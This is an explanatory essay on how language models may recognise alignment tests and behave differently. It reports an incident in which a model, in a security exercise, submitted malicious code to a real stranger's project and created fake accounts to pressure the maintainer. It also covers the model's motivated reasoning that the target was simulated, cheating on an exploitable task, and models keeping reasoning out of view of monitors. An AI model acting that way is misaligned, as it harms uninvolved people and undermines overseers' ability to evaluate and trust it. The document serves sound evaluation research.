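The largest difference is that a language model can recognise a test and behave differently because of it. A climate network that uses carbon dioxide to identify the year does something similar, but testing it on later years can expose the shortcut. A language model may recognise even a test it has never seen, because a newly written scenario can still contain a fictional company, an implausibly easy opportunity to misbehave, and tools that return slightly odd results. The model may pass because it notices these signs, then behave differently in deployment, where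 they are absent.

Apollo Research (2026) warns that a system capable of both deception and recognising tests could appear harmless in evaluations and act differently once deployed. This could also happen without deception, if a model learned to be careful in situations that look like safety tests because its training rewarded care there.

A short calculation shows how much recognition can weaken a held-out test. Suppose a model recognises a share a of test runs and never fails in those. In other runs, and in deployment, it fails at a rate p. The failure rate that testers observe is then

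(1 − a) × p

If p is 1% and a is 0.96, the observed rate falls to 0.04%, and the number of clean runs needed to reject p rises from 299 to 7,488. If a is 1, no number of runs is enough. Keeping the scenarios secret doesn't help, because the model reacts to the kind of scenario it is in.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported in December 2026 that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts.

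The calculation above is a worst case because it assumes that the model behaved differently in the full 96% of cases. A model can consider the possibility of a test and then dismiss it, or behave as it would have anyway.

Anthropic has some evidence about how often awareness of being tested affects the model's choices. According to cheema, an investigator with access to Mythos 5.2's internal signals examined transcripts of the company's automated audits, and a judge scored them. In 43% of the transcripts, the signals suggested that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. But cheema criticizes Anthropic for saying little about whether these choices made the model look safer, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the audit results for awareness.

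Most checks rely on what a model writes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares safety evaluations with ordinary use by how often the model Beam mentions being tested. A much higher rate in the evaluations would suggest that the evaluations look artificial. The rates were similar, except on prompts designed to talk Beam out of its rules, where it sometimes pointed out what the user was trying to do. Beam's developers caution that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

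The absence of something from a model's written reasoning may also be becoming less informative. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous limit was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI's technical report on this work, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Kelp and colleagues point out that a language model, unlike a weather model, can at least be asked to write out its reasoning, but these trends may reduce that advantage.

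### An attack on a real person

An incident at AISI in July 2026 is strong evidence against the idea that a model behaves badly in a test only because it is playing along with a scenario it knows to be fake. Evaluators who think a model knows it is being tested might be tempted to dismiss bad results this way, and good results as a performance for the testers.

AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 an exercise that required breaking into a simulated network and retrieving protected data. The testers deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure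 the project's maintainer into accepting it. In its reasoning, the model described the maintainer as a simulated part of the exercise. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated the incident for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They wanted to know whether the model would have stopped if it had understood that the maintainer was real. Models on long tasks work from a summary of what they have done so far. The team took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation without internet access.

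The attack rate did not fall, and Mythos 5 still attacked in every run with all 16 additions. Yet after about four additions, it usually said, when the team asked it directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. An explicit instruction not to attack worked better, but the model still attacked in three of 25 runs.

When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for concluding that they were not. It pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files. It sometimes cited the year, 2026, as evidence, though that date was correct. Järviniemi and colleagues counted 15 kinds of invalid reason, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training favoured conclusions that let the model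 finish its task, but they lacked the training records to check.

A model's statement that it is in a simulation is therefore poor evidence that it is in one, or that it would behave better if it knew it was not. Such statements also occur in ordinary use. OpenAI found them in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, according to Järviniemi and colleagues, who advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model suspects it is in a simulation.

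Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because a model may act more carefully when it suspects an alignment test. In an invented example, a sound model attacks in 1% of runs, whether or not it suspects a test. A flawed model attacks in 60% of runs when it suspects nothing, but in only 5% when it suspects a test. If the flawed model suspects a test in 96% of runs, its overall attack rate is 7.2%. One run without an attack then multiplies the odds that a model is sound by only 1.07, compared with 2.5 if the flawed model never suspected a test. One attack still multiplies the odds that the model is flawed by about 7.

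The example assumes that a sound model is as careful with targets it believes are simulated as with real ones. If a sound model attacked simulated targets in 5% of runs, an attack would raise the odds of a flaw by a factor of only 1.4. Evaluators who want to excuse bad behaviour as play-acting need evidence that the model would stop if the target were real, and the evidence for Mythos 5 suggests that it would not.

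### Whether newer models are safer or more aware

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises to see how common such attacks were. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, the main kind of reason it gave for not doing so, and how often it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not attacking | Called tool results fabricated |
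|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
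| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

Opus 5.5's perfect score is more reassuring than GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 mostly held back in the exercises because it saw practical obstacles, so it might attack more often if attacking were easier. In the replays of the July incident, it often continued an attack that was already under way. Opus 5.5 never continued the attack in the replays, and in the exercises it mostly reasoned that attacking was out of scope or harmful.

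The figures for GPT-6 Astra show that new scenarios can be plentiful without being convincing. Its 32% attack rate is still a bad sign, since the attacks went beyond its instructions even in a simulated world. But nobody can be sure how it would have behaved if it had believed its tools were real.

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often than it did, but they also suspected an alignment test much more often. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from the models suspecting a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

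The problem resembles separating the effect of a new cloud scheme from that of retuning, and the same design can help. Researchers need to test an older and a newer model, each with and without signs that it is being tested. peralice (2026), another LessWrong contributor, ran a small version of this experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, giving two Anthropic models a task with an obvious way to cheat. In half the conditions, the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The table gives the share of runs in which the model cheated.

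| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheated less both with and without the sentence, so its improvement was not only a response to the sentence. But the improvement was 23 percentage points without the sentence and 46 with it, so an evaluator who used only easily recognised tests would have measured twice the gain.

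These results come from a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls them very tentative. The sentence may also have worked partly as a hint to behave well. Because the task was an obvious trap, Fable 5.2 may sometimes have recognised it without being told. If so, 34% understates how often it would cheat on a task it didn't recognise as a trap. It exploited flaws in the scoring system on a more ordinary programming task.

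A stronger experiment would change the model's internal state instead of the prompt. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals partly for this reason. With that access, they could suppress the signals associated with recognising a test and rerun the same scenarios, checking that the change did not impair the model in other ways. If Opus 5.5 still refused to attack, better training would be the more likely explanation for its score. If it began to attack about as often as Mythos 5, most of the improvement would be due to awareness of being tested.
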